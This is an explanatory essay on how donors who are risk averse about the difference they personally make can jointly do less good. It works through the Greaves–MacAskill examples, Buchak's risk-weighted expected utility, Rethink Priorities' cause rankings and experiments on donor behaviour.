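# How donors who each want to be sure of making a difference can together do less good

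## What it means to be risk averse about one's own difference

Donors can rarely know beforehand what a gift will achieve. Some grants are safe and will very probably do a modest amount of good, like a donation to a local food bank. Others are long shots that will probably achieve nothing but would do a great deal of good if they worked. *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a report by Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares charitable causes, gives an example of each. The safe grant has a 99 per cent chance of saving 10 people. The long shot has a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,200 people and otherwise saves nobody. The long shot saves 12 people on average and the safe grant 9.9, but plenty of people who could afford only one would feel drawn to the safe grant. A donor who picks the long shot will almost certainly save no one, when the same money could have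 saved ten people.

When one donor plays safe, the loss looks small, about two lives on average. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argued in *On the desire to make a difference* that the loss can become certain when several donors choose this way. In their central case, two donors each pick a safe grant, and together they are certain to do less good than if both had picked long shots, because one of the two long shots was sure to succeed. The donors agree about what is good and about all the probabilities, and neither has the facts wrong. The loss comes from each donor's desire to be sure of having personally made a difference.

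### Expected value and risk aversion

The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. An even chance of 200 or nothing has an expected value of 100, the same as a sure 100.

A person is *risk averse* about a quantity if, when two options have the same expected amount of it, they prefer the one whose possible amounts are closer together. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, gives the example of someone who prefers 50 units of a good to an even chance of 25 or 75. Moving from the sure 50 to the gamble is a "mean-preserving spread", because the average stays the same while the possible amounts move apart. Most people are risk averse about money. Greaves, in a talk also titled *On the desire to make a difference*, notes that many would take $100 for sure over a coin flip for $200.

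The usual way to model this attitude is to score each amount on a curve that flattens as the amounts grow, then pick the option with the highest average score. With the square root, a convenient choice of curve, a sure 100 scores 10, while an even chance of 200 or nothing scores half of 14.1, or 7.1. A sure 50 also scores 7.1, so a donor who uses this scale would prefer any sure amount above 50 to the gamble.

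Long shots score poorly on a square-root scale. A chance *p* of an amount *M* scores *p*√*M*. To match a sure amount *s*, *M* has to equal *s*/*p*², which means that the long shot's expected value has to be *s*/*p*. A gamble with one chance in two must therefore be twice as good on average as the sure thing, and one with a chance in a hundred must be a hundred times as good. In the choice between 10 people and 1,200, the long shot would have to save about 98,000 people for a square-root donor to be indifferent. That is a strong aversion, and many real donors will have a milder one. The square root is used here to illustrate the reasoning, and the argument of Greaves and colleagues does not depend on that particular curve.

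Risk aversion can also come from how a donor weights results, without a flattening curve. Buchak's theory keeps the amounts of good unchanged but gives less weight to the better results, so a donor who cares most about how things go when they go badly might treat a 0.8 chance of some extra good as if it were 0.64. For gambles with a single prize, the two approaches can give exactly the same value. Squaring a probability of one half gives a quarter, and a quarter of 200 is again 50.

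Risk aversion is also different from *ambiguity aversion*, which is a dislike of not knowing the odds. An ambiguity-averse person may prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls rather than on one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, even though the prize is the same. Greaves and colleagues treat ambiguity aversion separately and find that it can also lead donors to a jointly worse result.

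### Three things a donor may care about

Risk aversion is always aversion to risk in something, and a donor has more than one candidate for the something.

Greaves and colleagues begin with an example in which Abdullah and Jacinta are each walking past a pond when they see a child in danger of drowning. There is room for only one rescuer, and Abdullah is better placed to save the child. But Jacinta is keen to be the one who does good, so she jumps in before he has the chance. Her choice makes sense if what matters to her is being the one who acts.

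Jacinta's jump makes no sense if what matters to her is the difference she makes. The *difference made* is how much better the outcome is if a person acts than if that person does nothing, taking into account how other people would respond. Had Jacinta done nothing, Abdullah would have jumped. If Abdullah would save the child nine times in ten and Jacinta seven times in ten, her jump lowers the child's chance of survival by two in ten. Whether she rescues the child herself doesn't affect this calculation. Greaves makes the same point about careers, noting that an animal lover who takes a job at a bank and pays for three workers at a shelter may make a bigger difference than one who works there.

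For a donor, "doing nothing" means something like leaving the money in the bank or spending it on expensive coffee. The baseline is not always so easy to identify, but Greaves and colleagues assume one for the sake of argument.

Last, a donor may care about how good the world is, whoever brings that about. A donor who maximises the expected goodness of the world will choose the same grants as one who maximises the expected difference they make. The expected difference from a grant is the expected goodness of the world with the grant minus the expected goodness of the world without it. The second number is the same for every grant the donor is considering, so subtracting it doesn't change how the grants rank.

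The two concerns do differ in what they lead a donor to hope for. Another of the paper's characters, Jon, hears of a landslide in a nearby town. If it is severe, 20 people are in danger and Jon's help will save 6 of them. If it is mild, 3 are in danger and he will save 2. If Jon wants above all to make a big difference, he will hope for the severe landslide, in which 14 people die rather than 1. That is an ugly thing to hope for, but the hope changes nothing, since Jon helps either way and cannot influence the landslide. If he could, its severity would count towards the difference he makes, and he would choose the mild one. Greaves and colleagues therefore leave it open whether Jon's case counts against caring about one's difference. Their main objection is about donors' choices, and it relies on cases that involve uncertainty.

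### Two kinds of risk aversion, and Evie's $1,000

*Difference-making risk aversion* is a preference for making a more certain difference oneself over a less certain one whose average is equal or somewhat higher. *Risk aversion about the world* is aversion to uncertainty in how good the world is overall, regardless of who brings it about. The two can be told apart because donors don't know how good the world would be without their gift, especially when the gift is meant to prevent a disaster that may or may not be coming. If a donor did know, the goodness of the world would equal the donor's difference plus a fixed number, so both would be equally uncertain and the two kinds of risk aversion would be hard to distinguish.

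In the paper by Greaves and colleagues, Evie has $1,000 to give. She is convinced that preventing early human extinction matters so much that money spent on it has the highest expected value. (Greaves's example in the talk is work on AI safety.) But she also thinks her $1,000 would almost certainly do next to no good there, with perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing early extinction. A global health charity would very probably do some modest good with the same money. Many people in Evie's position prefer the health charity, and when pressed they say the other gift is too risky.

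Whether a long shot is risky depends on what one measures. Evie's figures are too extreme to work with, so this example uses milder ones. Suppose the world is worth 10,000 if humanity avoids a certain catastrophe and 2,500 if it does not, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. A safe grant adds 75 whatever happens. A long shot cuts the chance of catastrophe to 9 per cent, so it has a 1 per cent chance of making a difference of 7,500 and a 99 per cent chance of making no difference. Both grants add 75 in expectation.

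| | Safe grant | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected difference made | 75 | 75 |
| Average square root of the donor's own difference | 8.66 | 0.87 |
| Average square root of the world's goodness | 95.41 | 95.50 |

A donor who applies the square root to their own difference finds the safe grant ten times better, while one who applies it to the world narrowly prefers the long shot. The long shot is like fire insurance. A policy is a poor gamble on its own because it nearly always pays nothing, but it removes risk for someone who owns a house because it pays exactly when the house has burned. Similarly, the long shot does all its good in a world that was otherwise heading for the catastrophe.

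Greaves and colleagues point out that the distinction still applies if a donor instead explains the reluctance by saying that one should ignore chances as small as Evie's. The chance that Evie makes the difference is tiny, but the probability of extinction itself may be far from tiny, and someone looking at the state of the world isn't justified in ignoring it.

Rethink Priorities found a similar split when it modelled actual causes. Its models of risk aversion about the world gave extra weight to the worst outcomes, and extinction-risk projects came out well ahead of the alternatives, provided that their benefits lasted at least 10,000 years and the donor was not also averse to ambiguity. When the donor was instead averse to personally failing to avert a catastrophe, or to causing one, even slight aversion made the riskier of these projects look worse than doing nothing. In one of the models,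 a donor who needs at least a 3 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people to give up the certainty of saving 10 would fund none of the extinction-risk projects, and the square-root donor would need a 10 per cent chance.

Risk aversion about the world can count for or against the long shot, however, as Greaves and colleagues say. Mogensen reports that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has even argued that a strong default of avoiding risk would push some utilitarians towards favouring early extinction over survival. A long future could contain enormous suffering as well as enormous happiness, and someone who gives enough weight to the worst cases may prefer that there be none. Evie's case therefore supports only the claim that a donor cannot get from "I dislike risk" to "I should fund the safe grant" without saying that they mean risk to their own difference.

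In more ordinary cases, risk aversion about the world hardly affects a small donor, because one gift is too small a part of the total for its spread to matter. If the world is already worth 1,000,000 and the uncertainty about the gift is independent of the uncertainty about everything else, a sure gain of 100 raises the expected square root of the world's value by 0.0500, and so does an even chance of gaining 200.

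### Dominance and equilibrium

To say that one result is certainly worse than another, or that a donor's choice fails to track the good, takes three more definitions.

One option *statewise dominates* another if it is at least as good in every possible case and better in at least one. For example, if one grant saves 5 people when a coin lands heads and 6 when it lands tails, and another saves 5 either way, the first statewise dominates the second.

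One option *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Compare a world worth 10 on heads and 20 on tails with a world worth 21 on heads and 10 on tails. The second stochastically dominates the first because both are sure to reach 10, both have an even chance of reaching 20, and only the second can reach 21. It does not statewise dominate the first, because the first is better on tails. But a person who cares only about how good the world is has no reason to care which side of the coin brings the good result, and Greaves and colleagues hold that such a person must prefer the second.

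An *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of choices in which nobody would prefer to change their own choice, given what the others choose. If Malin and Jill both prefer curry to pizza but care most about eating together, and each expects the other at the pizza place, then both going for pizza is an equilibrium.

This equilibrium is a poor one, since both would have been happier going for curry, which would also have been an equilibrium. They could have agreed on curry with a phone call. Greaves and colleagues wanted a notion of failure that communication could not fix, so they define *strong collective defeat* as a situation in which donors share the same probabilities, yet every equilibrium of their choices is statewise dominated in goodness by another set of choices available to them.

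### Where the argument came from

The idea that people can each succeed by their own standards and jointly fail is much older. Derek Parfit applied it to moral philosophy in an article on common-sense morality, Parfit (1979), and at greater length in the book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984). He called a theory about what people should do "directly collectively self-defeating" if, when everyone successfully follows it, everyone's aims under that theory are certain to fare worse than if no one had. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners face 2 years each if both stay silent and 10 each if both confess; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves 12. Confessing saves a prisoner two years whatever the other does. So both confess, and each serves eight years more than if both had stayed silent.

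Parfit showed that this cannot happen to people whose theory gives them a common aim, such as making the outcome as good as possible. If their acts together produce the best outcome, none of them could have improved it by acting differently, so each has done what the theory asks. The problem can arise only when aims differ from person to person, as they do when each person wants their own life to go well. Donors who agree completely about what is good still have different aims if each wants to make a difference personally, so Parfit's problem can arise in philanthropy.

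Economists have approached the subject by studying donors' motives. *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni 1990) models donors who care whether a gift is their own or someone else's, because giving brings them a "warm glow". *A theory of impact philanthropy* (Duncan 2004) describes the "impact philanthropist", who wants to make a difference personally and can therefore feel less fulfilled when others also give. Such a philanthropist "cannot enjoy saving children if the children save themselves", in a line quoted by Greaves and colleagues. There is some evidence that real donors have both kinds of motive. Null had 200 donors divide gifts among development charities with similar missions. Most gave to several at once even when one offered better matching funds, and so gave up matching money equal to a quarter of their gifts. By Null's analysis, two thirds of those who split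 their gifts did so for the warm glow, and the rest did so because they were risk averse about the good their gifts would do.

Snowden (2019) argues in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that avoiding risk is not a good reason to divide one's money among charities. In his view, people may avoid risk on their own behalf, but when they choose for others they should maximise expected welfare, which in simple cases means giving everything to one charity. Buchak holds that avoiding risk can be a good reason to divide one's money. They disagree about whether a person who wants the most good may be risk averse about it at all.

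Greaves et al. (2024) don't need to settle that dispute, because their argument is about risk aversion over the difference the donor makes. They take pure benevolence to mean preferring one thing to another exactly when it is better, and they conclude that difference-making risk aversion cannot be an expression of it. They don't call the preference wrong, and they allow that a donor might have it for another reason, such as wanting a meaningful life. Their peer-reviewed paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in June 2024, under the same title as their September 2022 working paper.

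## Recognising the preference in a single donor's choices

Mustafa, another donor in the paper by Greaves and colleagues, has $1,000 to give and two charities on his shortlist. The Against Malaria Foundation hands out insecticide-treated bednets, which save the lives of young children. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative treats children for parasitic worms, which helps them stay in school. Mustafa thinks both do a lot of good on average and the malaria charity does slightly more. But he thinks each has a 50 per cent chance of doing no net good in the long run.

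If Mustafa gives the whole $1,000 to one charity, there is a 50 per cent chance that his money does no good. If he gives $500 to each, his money does no good only if both charities fail. The charities work in such different ways that one could easily fail without the other. If their chances of failing are independent, splitting the gift cuts his chance of doing no good from 50 per cent to 25 per cent.

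To see how much good the split loses, suppose $1,000 does 104 units of good at the malaria charity if its work pays off, and 100 units at the deworming charity if its work pays off.

| | Chance of doing no good | Expected difference made |
|---|---|---|
| All to the malaria charity | 50% | 52 |
| All to the deworming charity | 50% | 50 |
| Half to each | 25% | 51 |

A donor who maximises expected value gives everything to the malaria charity, even if that gains only one unit over splitting the money. A donor with difference-making risk aversion may well give up that unit and split the money for better odds of making a difference. But other donors could choose the same split for different reasons, so the choice alone isn't enough to identify a donor's reason. Asking what would change the donor's mind helps to identify it.

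### Other reasons for the same choice

Some donors don't believe the estimates. Suppose the choice is between a 99 per cent chance of saving 10 people and a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,200. A donor who suspects that the long shot would save only 600 if it succeeded will put its expected value at 6 lives, below the safe grant's 9.9, and will pick the safe grant without being risk averse. Choosing the safe grant shows risk aversion only if the long shot still has the higher expected value once the donor has allowed for every doubt. Mustafa's doubts don't explain his split, because he has already counted the 50 per cent chance of failure in judging the malaria charity to be slightly better.

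Other donors dislike not knowing the odds, a preference called ambiguity aversion. In the talk, Greaves and colleagues contrast health charities, which can run randomised trials, with AI safety, where a donor who writes down a probability may feel they are making it up. Ambiguity aversion too favours the health charity only if the donor applies it to the difference they themselves make. Humanity's prospects were already extremely ambiguous, and there is no particular reason to think that one gift to AI safety would make them more so.

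Diminishing returns are a good reason to split a large gift. If the second half of the money would do much less than the first half at the same charity, sending it elsewhere does more good on average. But $1,000 is a tiny part of a big charity's budget. Null's *Warm Glow, Information, and Inefficient Charitable Giving* treats the good done per dollar as roughly constant over the range any one donor would give, which seems reasonable. A donor concerned about diminishing returns will want to know how much each charity receives from everyone, and will be content to send a small gift to one place. Someone who would split $10 the same way as $1,000 has a reason other than diminishing returns.

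Mustafa might also be unsure how to compare a child's life with years of schooling. JKM (2023), in *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of Rethink Priorities' work, favours weighting each moral theory by the probability that it is correct and then choosing the action with the highest average moral worth. A small donor who does this will still usually give everything to one charity. Donors who would rather give each moral view a share of the budget will split. To find out whether Mustafa is one of them, we could ask whether he would still split if he were certain that both charities' work would succeed. He would then run no risk of doing no good, so difference-making risk aversion would give him no reason to split. He would still have a reason if he wanted to give each moral view a share, or if he just enjoyed supporting several charities.

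That leaves risk aversion about the world's total value, which hardly affects a donor as small as Mustafa. In the earlier example of a world worth 1,000,000, the expected square root of the world's value rises by 0.0260 if he gives everything to the malaria charity and by 0.0255 if he splits his donation. A donor who applies the square root to the world's value therefore doesn't split.

The case is a little more complicated if bednets might do no good anywhere, because then everyone's donations for bednets would fail together. Someone who is risk averse about the world would want total health spending spread across both approaches. But Mustafa's $1,000 can do very little to change that balance, and it helps most if he gives it all to whichever approach has too little money. Splitting it evenly makes sense as protection only if he wants to protect the effect of his own donation.

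### Putting the preference into a formula

The essay *Better difference-making views* describes the standard model of the preference, which applies a flattening curve to the difference between each option and a default, usually doing nothing.

With the square root as the curve, giving everything to the malaria charity scores half of √104, or 5.10. An even split has four equally likely results, 0, 50, 52 and 102, and their square roots average 6.10, so a square-root donor splits. The even split scores higher than giving everything to the malaria charity unless a successful bednet programme does more than about 2.4 times as much good as a successful deworming programme. Near that point, a donor who splits gives up almost 30 per cent of the expected good to halve the chance of doing none.

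The main alternative is the weighting approach from Buchak's theory, known as *risk-weighted expected utility*. Buchak's theory ranks options by how good their outcomes are, but one can put differences into the same formula. List the possible differences from worst to best as *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on up to *d*ₙ, and write *P*ᵢ for the chance of making a difference of at least *d*ᵢ. The value of the option is then

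*d*₁ + *r*(*P*₂)(*d*₂ − *d*₁) + *r*(*P*₃)(*d*₃ − *d*₂) + … + *r*(*P*ₙ)(*d*ₙ − *d*ₙ₋₁)

The donor starts from the worst possible result and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by a weight *r*(*P*), where *P* is the chance of doing at least that well. If *r*(*P*) equals *P*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If *r*(*P*) is *P*², the donor gives every uncertain improvement less weight than its probability.

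The worst result of Mustafa's split is 0. A 75 per cent chance of reaching 50 adds 0.5625 × 50, or 28.125. A 50 per cent chance of reaching 52 adds 0.25 × 2, or 0.5. A 25 per cent chance of reaching 102 adds 0.0625 × 50, or 3.125. The total is 31.75. Giving everything to the malaria charity is worth 0.25 × 104, or 26, so this donor splits as well.

An advantage of this formula is that it can handle gifts that make things worse. A square root function can't, because those gifts have negative value and negative numbers have no real square root.

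### How the preference changes the ranking of causes

Laura Duffy applied this formula to actual causes in the Rethink Priorities report, using a version that Duffy built with a colleague, Hayley Clatterbuck.

Duffy compared nine projects. Two were in global health: the Against Malaria Foundation, and a campaign for road safety laws with about a 24 per cent chance of success. Three were for animals: campaigns to get companies to stop using eggs from caged hens, equipment to stun farmed shrimp before slaughter, and a hypothetical project to reduce the ammonia in shrimp ponds. The other four were projects to reduce existential risk. The "risky" type had a larger average effect than the "conservative" type, but was less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Duffy modelled each type twice, once with benefits lasting 100 to 1,000 years and once with benefits lasting 10,000 to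 100,000 years.

The model measures good in years of healthy human life, with animals' suffering converted into the same unit. The scores below, as corrected in November 2023, show the good done per $1,000 spent, as powers of ten. A score of 3 means about 1,000 units of good, and −3 means about 1,000 units of harm. The columns use somewhat different units, so the scores are best compared within a column.

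| Project | Expected value | Averse to risk in own difference | Averse to bad states of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, risky, long-lasting | 5.0 | −5.3 | 4.3 |
| Existential risk, conservative, long-lasting | 4.6 | −3.8 | 3.9 |
| Shrimp, ammonia | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Existential risk, risky, shorter | 3.2 | −3.3 | 2.3 |
| Hens, cage-free campaigns | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Existential risk, conservative, shorter | 2.8 | −1.8 | 1.9 |
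| Shrimp, stunning | 1.6 | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The middle column shows the results for a moderate degree of difference-making risk aversion. All four existential-risk projects fall below zero, and the one with the highest expected value comes last. The right-hand column uses Buchak's theory in its original form, and the long-lasting existential-risk projects still rank highest.

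A donor's dislike of risk can turn a project's value from strongly positive to strongly negative if the project could backfire. Imagine a project with two chances in a million of preventing a loss of a billion units, and one chance in a million of causing such a loss. Its expected value is 1,000. Take the mildly risk-averse donor from earlier, who needs a 3 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people before giving up the certainty of saving 10. If *r*(*P*) is a power of *P*, the power has to be about 1.31. This donor seems fairly ordinary in everyday gambles, treating a 50 per cent chance as if it were 40 per cent. But when they value the project, they treat the chance of causing the loss as about 1.3 times its real size, and the chance of preventing it as about one sixtieth of its real size. The project's value to them is therefore about −1,280.

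Donors with this preference would not always choose global health. The cage-free campaigns come first in the middle column, more than ten times ahead of the malaria charity, because each dollar affects so many hens and there is evidence that such campaigns work. But Duffy also assumed that hens are very likely to be sentient and can suffer a good deal compared with humans. If they can suffer much less than that, the campaigns are probably less than ten times as good as the malaria charity. The preference also matters within a single cause. The road safety campaign has about the same expected value as the malaria charity, but a low to moderate aversion to having no effect cuts its relative value by at least half.

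Duffy also modelled donors who care about lowering the probability of a catastrophe, whether or not one would have happened. When such a donor is strongly averse to ambiguity, the risky long-lasting project is still worse than doing nothing, with a score of −5.1, but the conservative project scores 4.4. A donor who cares about lowering the probability may therefore still fund existential-risk work. This preference differs from difference-making risk aversion as defined here, because lowering the chance of a disaster that was never going to happen doesn't change the outcome.

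The exact scores are less reliable than the pattern. Duffy describes many of the inputs as guesses or matters of judgement, and the models leave out diminishing returns and consider each project alone. The high expected values at the top of the table also depend on benefits lasting at least 10,000 years. JKM says another post in the same Rethink Priorities series suggests that a reduction in existential risk is unlikely to last more than 50 years. If that is right, a donor who turns down existential-risk work may be giving up much less than the table implies, or nothing.

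A companion analysis by Duffy counted only the next few generations. On that basis, according to JKM's summary, existential-risk work may not be orders of magnitude better than the best projects in other causes, especially for risk-averse donors. Rethink Priorities' chief executives have since said they intend to build several decision theories into the organisation's models.

### What donors do in experiments

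Null ran an experiment to find out why donors divide their gifts among charities. Most of the participants, who were members of Kiwanis, Lions and Rotary clubs, did so even when this cost the charities matching money. They could give to CARE, Mercy Corps, Oxfam America and a charity they already supported, and 70 per cent gave to more than one of the first three. When Null raised the matching rate for one charity, very few donors moved their whole gift to it. In further rounds the matching rates were uncertain, and Null used the donors' choices in those rounds to identify a third of those who divided their gifts as risk averse.

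Null did not ask whether these people were averse to risk in how well the world goes overall or in how much difference they made themselves. But the first kind of risk aversion has almost no effect on gifts this small, so the second is more likely.

Another of Null's findings fits less well with the idea that donors want to be sure of their impact. Null offered to tell donors in advance which charity would receive the highest matching rate, in return for a small part of their money. Only 40 per cent accepted. A donor who disliked uncertainty about their impact should have wanted this information, since it would have removed much of the uncertainty.

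People who say that a gift is too risky may also be looking for a reason to keep their money. Earlier experiments had commonly found that people give less when their gift is at greater risk of having less impact. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, tested whether people were using the risk as an excuse. The participants were 100 Stanford undergraduates, and the charity was the American Red Cross. Exley first found the donation that each student valued as much as $10 for themselves. The students then chose between sure amounts and lotteries that paid out either to them or to the charity.

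When the students chose between a sure donation and a lottery for the charity, they had nothing to gain for themselves. A 5 per cent risk that the charity would get nothing then lowered the value they put on the lottery by 8 per cent, and a 50 per cent risk by about 50 per cent. When they chose between the charity's lottery and a sure payment to themselves, the same risks lowered the value they put on the lottery by 32 per cent and 60 per cent. The students also became more tolerant of risk in lotteries that paid out to themselves when the alternative was a sure donation. Students who were more selfish when there was no risk were more likely to show this pattern.

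The figure of 50 per cent is what a risk-neutral person would give, whereas a square-root donor would have cut the value of an even chance by 75 per cent. So when the students' own money was not at stake, they showed little aversion to risk in what the charity received, at least on average and for small sums. The lowest chance of success in Exley's lotteries was 5 per cent, though, so the results provide little evidence about how people respond to a chance in a million.

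Exley's design also suggests asking a donor who calls a long shot too risky which grant they would fund if the money were already committed to charity. If they would choose the long shot, the risk was an excuse for keeping the money. Mustafa has already decided to give away his $1,000, so this explanation doesn't apply to him.

### Swap and sweeten

When several donors play safe and jointly do less good, any one of them can reply that they had no control over the others. Greaves and colleagues therefore give a second argument that involves only one donor. In their example, "Swap and sweeten", someone is about to flip a fair coin, and the donor can do nothing, choose A or choose B. The amount *x* is positive.

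| | World if heads | World if tails | Difference if heads | Difference if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + *x* | 0 | 20 + *x* |

B gives the world the same outcomes as A with heads and tails swapped, plus an extra *x* in the better one. B therefore stochastically dominates A.

A donor who looks only at their own difference compares a sure 10 from A with an even chance of nothing or 20 + *x* from B. On the square-root scale, A scores √10, or 3.16. If *x* is 10, B scores half of √30, or 2.74, so the donor chooses A. The scores are equal when half of √(20 + *x*) is √10, which means *x* is 20. For any *x* between 0 and 20, the donor chooses A even though it is worse for the world. When *x* is just below 20, the donor turns down B although it would make nearly twice as large a difference on average.

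A footnote in the 2022 working paper by Greaves and colleagues gives the threshold as 2.5 instead of 20. The footnote is probably left over from the version of the example in the talk, where B adds *x* on heads as well and 2.5 is correct. In that version, the differences from B are *x* and 20 + *x*, and their square roots average exactly √10 when *x* is 2.5. With the working paper's own table, the threshold is 20, which makes the donor's mistake considerably more serious. At a threshold of 2.5, the donor would never turn down more than a 25 per cent increase in the expected difference.

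The argument doesn't depend on the square root. Anyone who is risk averse about the difference they make prefers a sure 10 to an even chance of 0 or 20. Unless their preferences jump, they will still prefer the sure 10 when the 20 is raised very slightly, and at that point B stochastically dominates A.

Like fire insurance, B does good exactly when things would otherwise have gone badly, so the value of the outcome never falls below 10. The donor mistakenly subtracts what would have happened anyway, which makes B look like a gamble that achieves nothing half the time.

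The same mistake can stop a donor from acting at all. In an example from *Better difference-making views*, doing nothing leads to a tornado in one of two equally likely cases, and acting leads to a tornado in the other. The chance of a tornado is 50 per cent either way. But acting will either prevent a tornado or cause one, so a donor who is averse to risk in the difference they make would rather do nothing. They would still prefer to do nothing if acting brought a small extra benefit, even though acting would then stochastically dominate doing nothing. Almost anything a donor does could have large unintended effects of this kind, so the preference may count against many gifts.

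A donor with this preference will never choose a stochastically dominated option if the baseline, the value of the world without the gift, is fixed. In that case, Mustafa's split is not dominated, because it gives him a better chance of doing at least 50 units of good than the malaria charity alone does, although a worse chance of doing at least 104. The donor can choose a dominated option when the baseline is uncertain. One way to repair the preference for such cases is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before subtracting the baseline.

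## Testing two donors for collective defeat

In "Swap and sweeten", a coin toss determines what would happen without the donor's gift. Another donor's gift can create the same kind of uncertainty, and the two donors can then do less good together than they could have, even though neither picks a stochastically dominated option.

### Rio and Renzo

In the central example of Greaves and colleagues, Rio and Renzo can each fund a safe grant or a long shot. A safe grant certainly saves two lives but also does a small harm, as bad as the loss of *x* lives, so overall it does as much good as saving 2 − *x* lives. A long shot has an even chance of saving four lives or none. Most real long shots have much worse odds, but an even chance keeps the arithmetic simple. The same coin toss decides both long shots. Rio's succeeds on heads and Renzo's on tails, so if they both fund long shots, exactly one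 succeeds.

Suppose *x* is 0.5. The table shows the total good done, in lives saved. Where it gives two figures, each has an even chance.

| | Renzo does nothing | Renzo funds the safe grant | Renzo funds the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio does nothing | 0 | 1.5 | 0 or 4 |
| Rio funds the safe grant | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 or 5.5 |
| Rio funds the long shot | 0 or 4 | 1.5 or 5.5 | 4 |

The difference Rio makes is the total in the row Rio chooses minus the total in the top row, taken separately for heads and tails. In every column, the safe grant makes a difference of 1.5 and the long shot makes a difference of either 0 or 4. This is true even in the bottom right corner, where the total is 4 whichever way the coin lands. Without Rio's gift, that total would have been 0 on heads and 4 on tails, so Rio makes a difference of 4 on heads and 0 on tails.

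On the square-root scale, the safe grant scores √1.5, or 1.22, and the long shot scores half of √4, or 1. Rio and Renzo therefore each fund the safe grant, whatever the other does. Together they do 3 lives' worth of good when they could have been certain of 4.

The loss can be larger than that. A square-root donor prefers the safe grant as long as *x* is below 1, and when *x* is just below 1, the pair do only slightly more than 2 lives' worth of good. The less risk-averse donor described earlier, who treats a 50 per cent chance as if it were 40 per cent, values the long shot at 1.6 lives and prefers the safe grant when *x* is below 0.4. Two such donors can lose up to about 0.8 of the 4 lives. Unless their preferences jump, donors who are at all averse to risk in the difference they make will accept some harm for the sake of certainty, so there is some *x* for which the pair lose out.

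Telling Rio what Renzo will do doesn't help. Suppose Rio learns that Renzo has already funded the long shot. If Rio adds the safe grant, the total will be 1.5 or 5.5, with an average of 3.5. If Rio adds the other long shot, the total will be 4 for certain, because Rio's grant succeeds exactly when Renzo's fails. Anyone neutral or averse to risk in the total would choose the long shot, but Rio still chooses the safe grant.

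### A test for strong collective defeat

Strictly speaking, Greaves and colleagues define strong collective defeat as a property of a group's preferences, which have it if they lead to such a defeat in at least one decision. To find out whether a particular decision is of this kind, take three steps:

1. List every combination of choices open to the donors. Write down how good the world would be under each one, for each way the uncertainty could turn out. Check that the donors agree about these figures and about the probabilities.
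2. Work out which option each donor would prefer for every combination of choices the others might make, and use this to find the equilibria.
3. For each equilibrium, look for another combination that statewise dominates it. If every equilibrium has one, the decision is a case of strong collective defeat.

Step 2 uses the difference each donor makes, while step 3 uses the goodness of the world. This is because donors with difference-making risk aversion choose by the difference they make themselves.

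Rio and Renzo agree about the coin and about the value of a life. Each prefers the safe grant whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to make safe grants. Two long shots would together do 4 lives' worth of good whether the coin lands heads or tails, compared with 3 for two safe grants, so the two donors meet the test for collective defeat.

The better combination may require several donors to change at once. If Rio alone switched to the long shot, the total on tails would fall from 3 to 1.5. Step 3 is demanding because it requires the other combination to be at least as good in every case. If both long shots had any chance of failing together, two safe grants would be better in that case, so the long shots would not meet the test even if they were far better on average.

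Some groups have no equilibrium. For example, one donor may want to fund the same project as the other, while the other wants to fund a different one. The claim that every equilibrium is dominated is then trivially true because there are none, so the test should apply only to groups with at least one equilibrium.

In the talk, Greaves and colleagues used a stricter definition, which requires the donors to reach a dominated result whatever they believe about each other's choices. Rio and Renzo meet this definition too. The later definition also covers donors whose preferred grant depends on what the others fund.

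### Why donors with a shared measure can avoid it

Donors who all maximise the expected value of one shared measure of good cannot suffer strong collective defeat. The proof extends Parfit's point about common aims to choices under uncertainty. If the donors share both the measure and the probabilities, they all assign the same expected value to each combination of choices. Let A be the combination with the highest expected value. If all the others do their part in A, no donor can raise the expected value by choosing differently, because no combination has a higher expected value than A. A is therefore an equilibrium.

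Greaves and colleagues end their proof there, but showing that nothing dominates A takes one more step. A combination that dominated A would be at least as good in every case and better in some case that could happen. Its expected value would then be higher than A's, which is impossible.

The proof doesn't require the donors to be risk neutral. They could use the square root of the world's goodness as their measure, as long as they all use it. The proof doesn't apply to Rio and Renzo because they have no shared score. If Rio funds the safe grant and Renzo funds the long shot, Rio scores the combination at 1.22 and Renzo scores it at 1.

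The proof shows that a good equilibrium exists, but donors may still end up in a bad one. Suppose that Rio and Renzo apply the square root to the total number of lives saved, that nothing else affects the total, and that *x* is only 0.1. Two safe grants then score √3.8, or 1.95. If one donor switches to a long shot, the total is 1.9 or 5.9 and the average score falls to 1.90, so neither wants to switch alone. Two safe grants are therefore an equilibrium for these donors too, but they are dominated by two long shots, which score 2.00 and are also an equilibrium. Talking to each other is enough for the donors to move to the better equilibrium, and neither will then want to switch back.

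The economists Marschak and Radner pointed out in 1972 that when everyone has the same payoff, the best combination of choices is always an equilibrium. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to people who must all follow the same rule. In one of its examples, two identical taxis can each take one group of passengers home or another group to work. If they choose different trips, both groups get a ride. If they have to follow the same rule and cannot agree who goes where, the best they can do is each toss a coin, which gives 1.5 trips on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, so it is an equilibrium, but together they could do better if one were more likely to choose the trip home and the other the trip to work. Two donors with a common aim could be in the same position if each of two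 projects needed exactly one grant and the donors had no way of dividing the projects between them.

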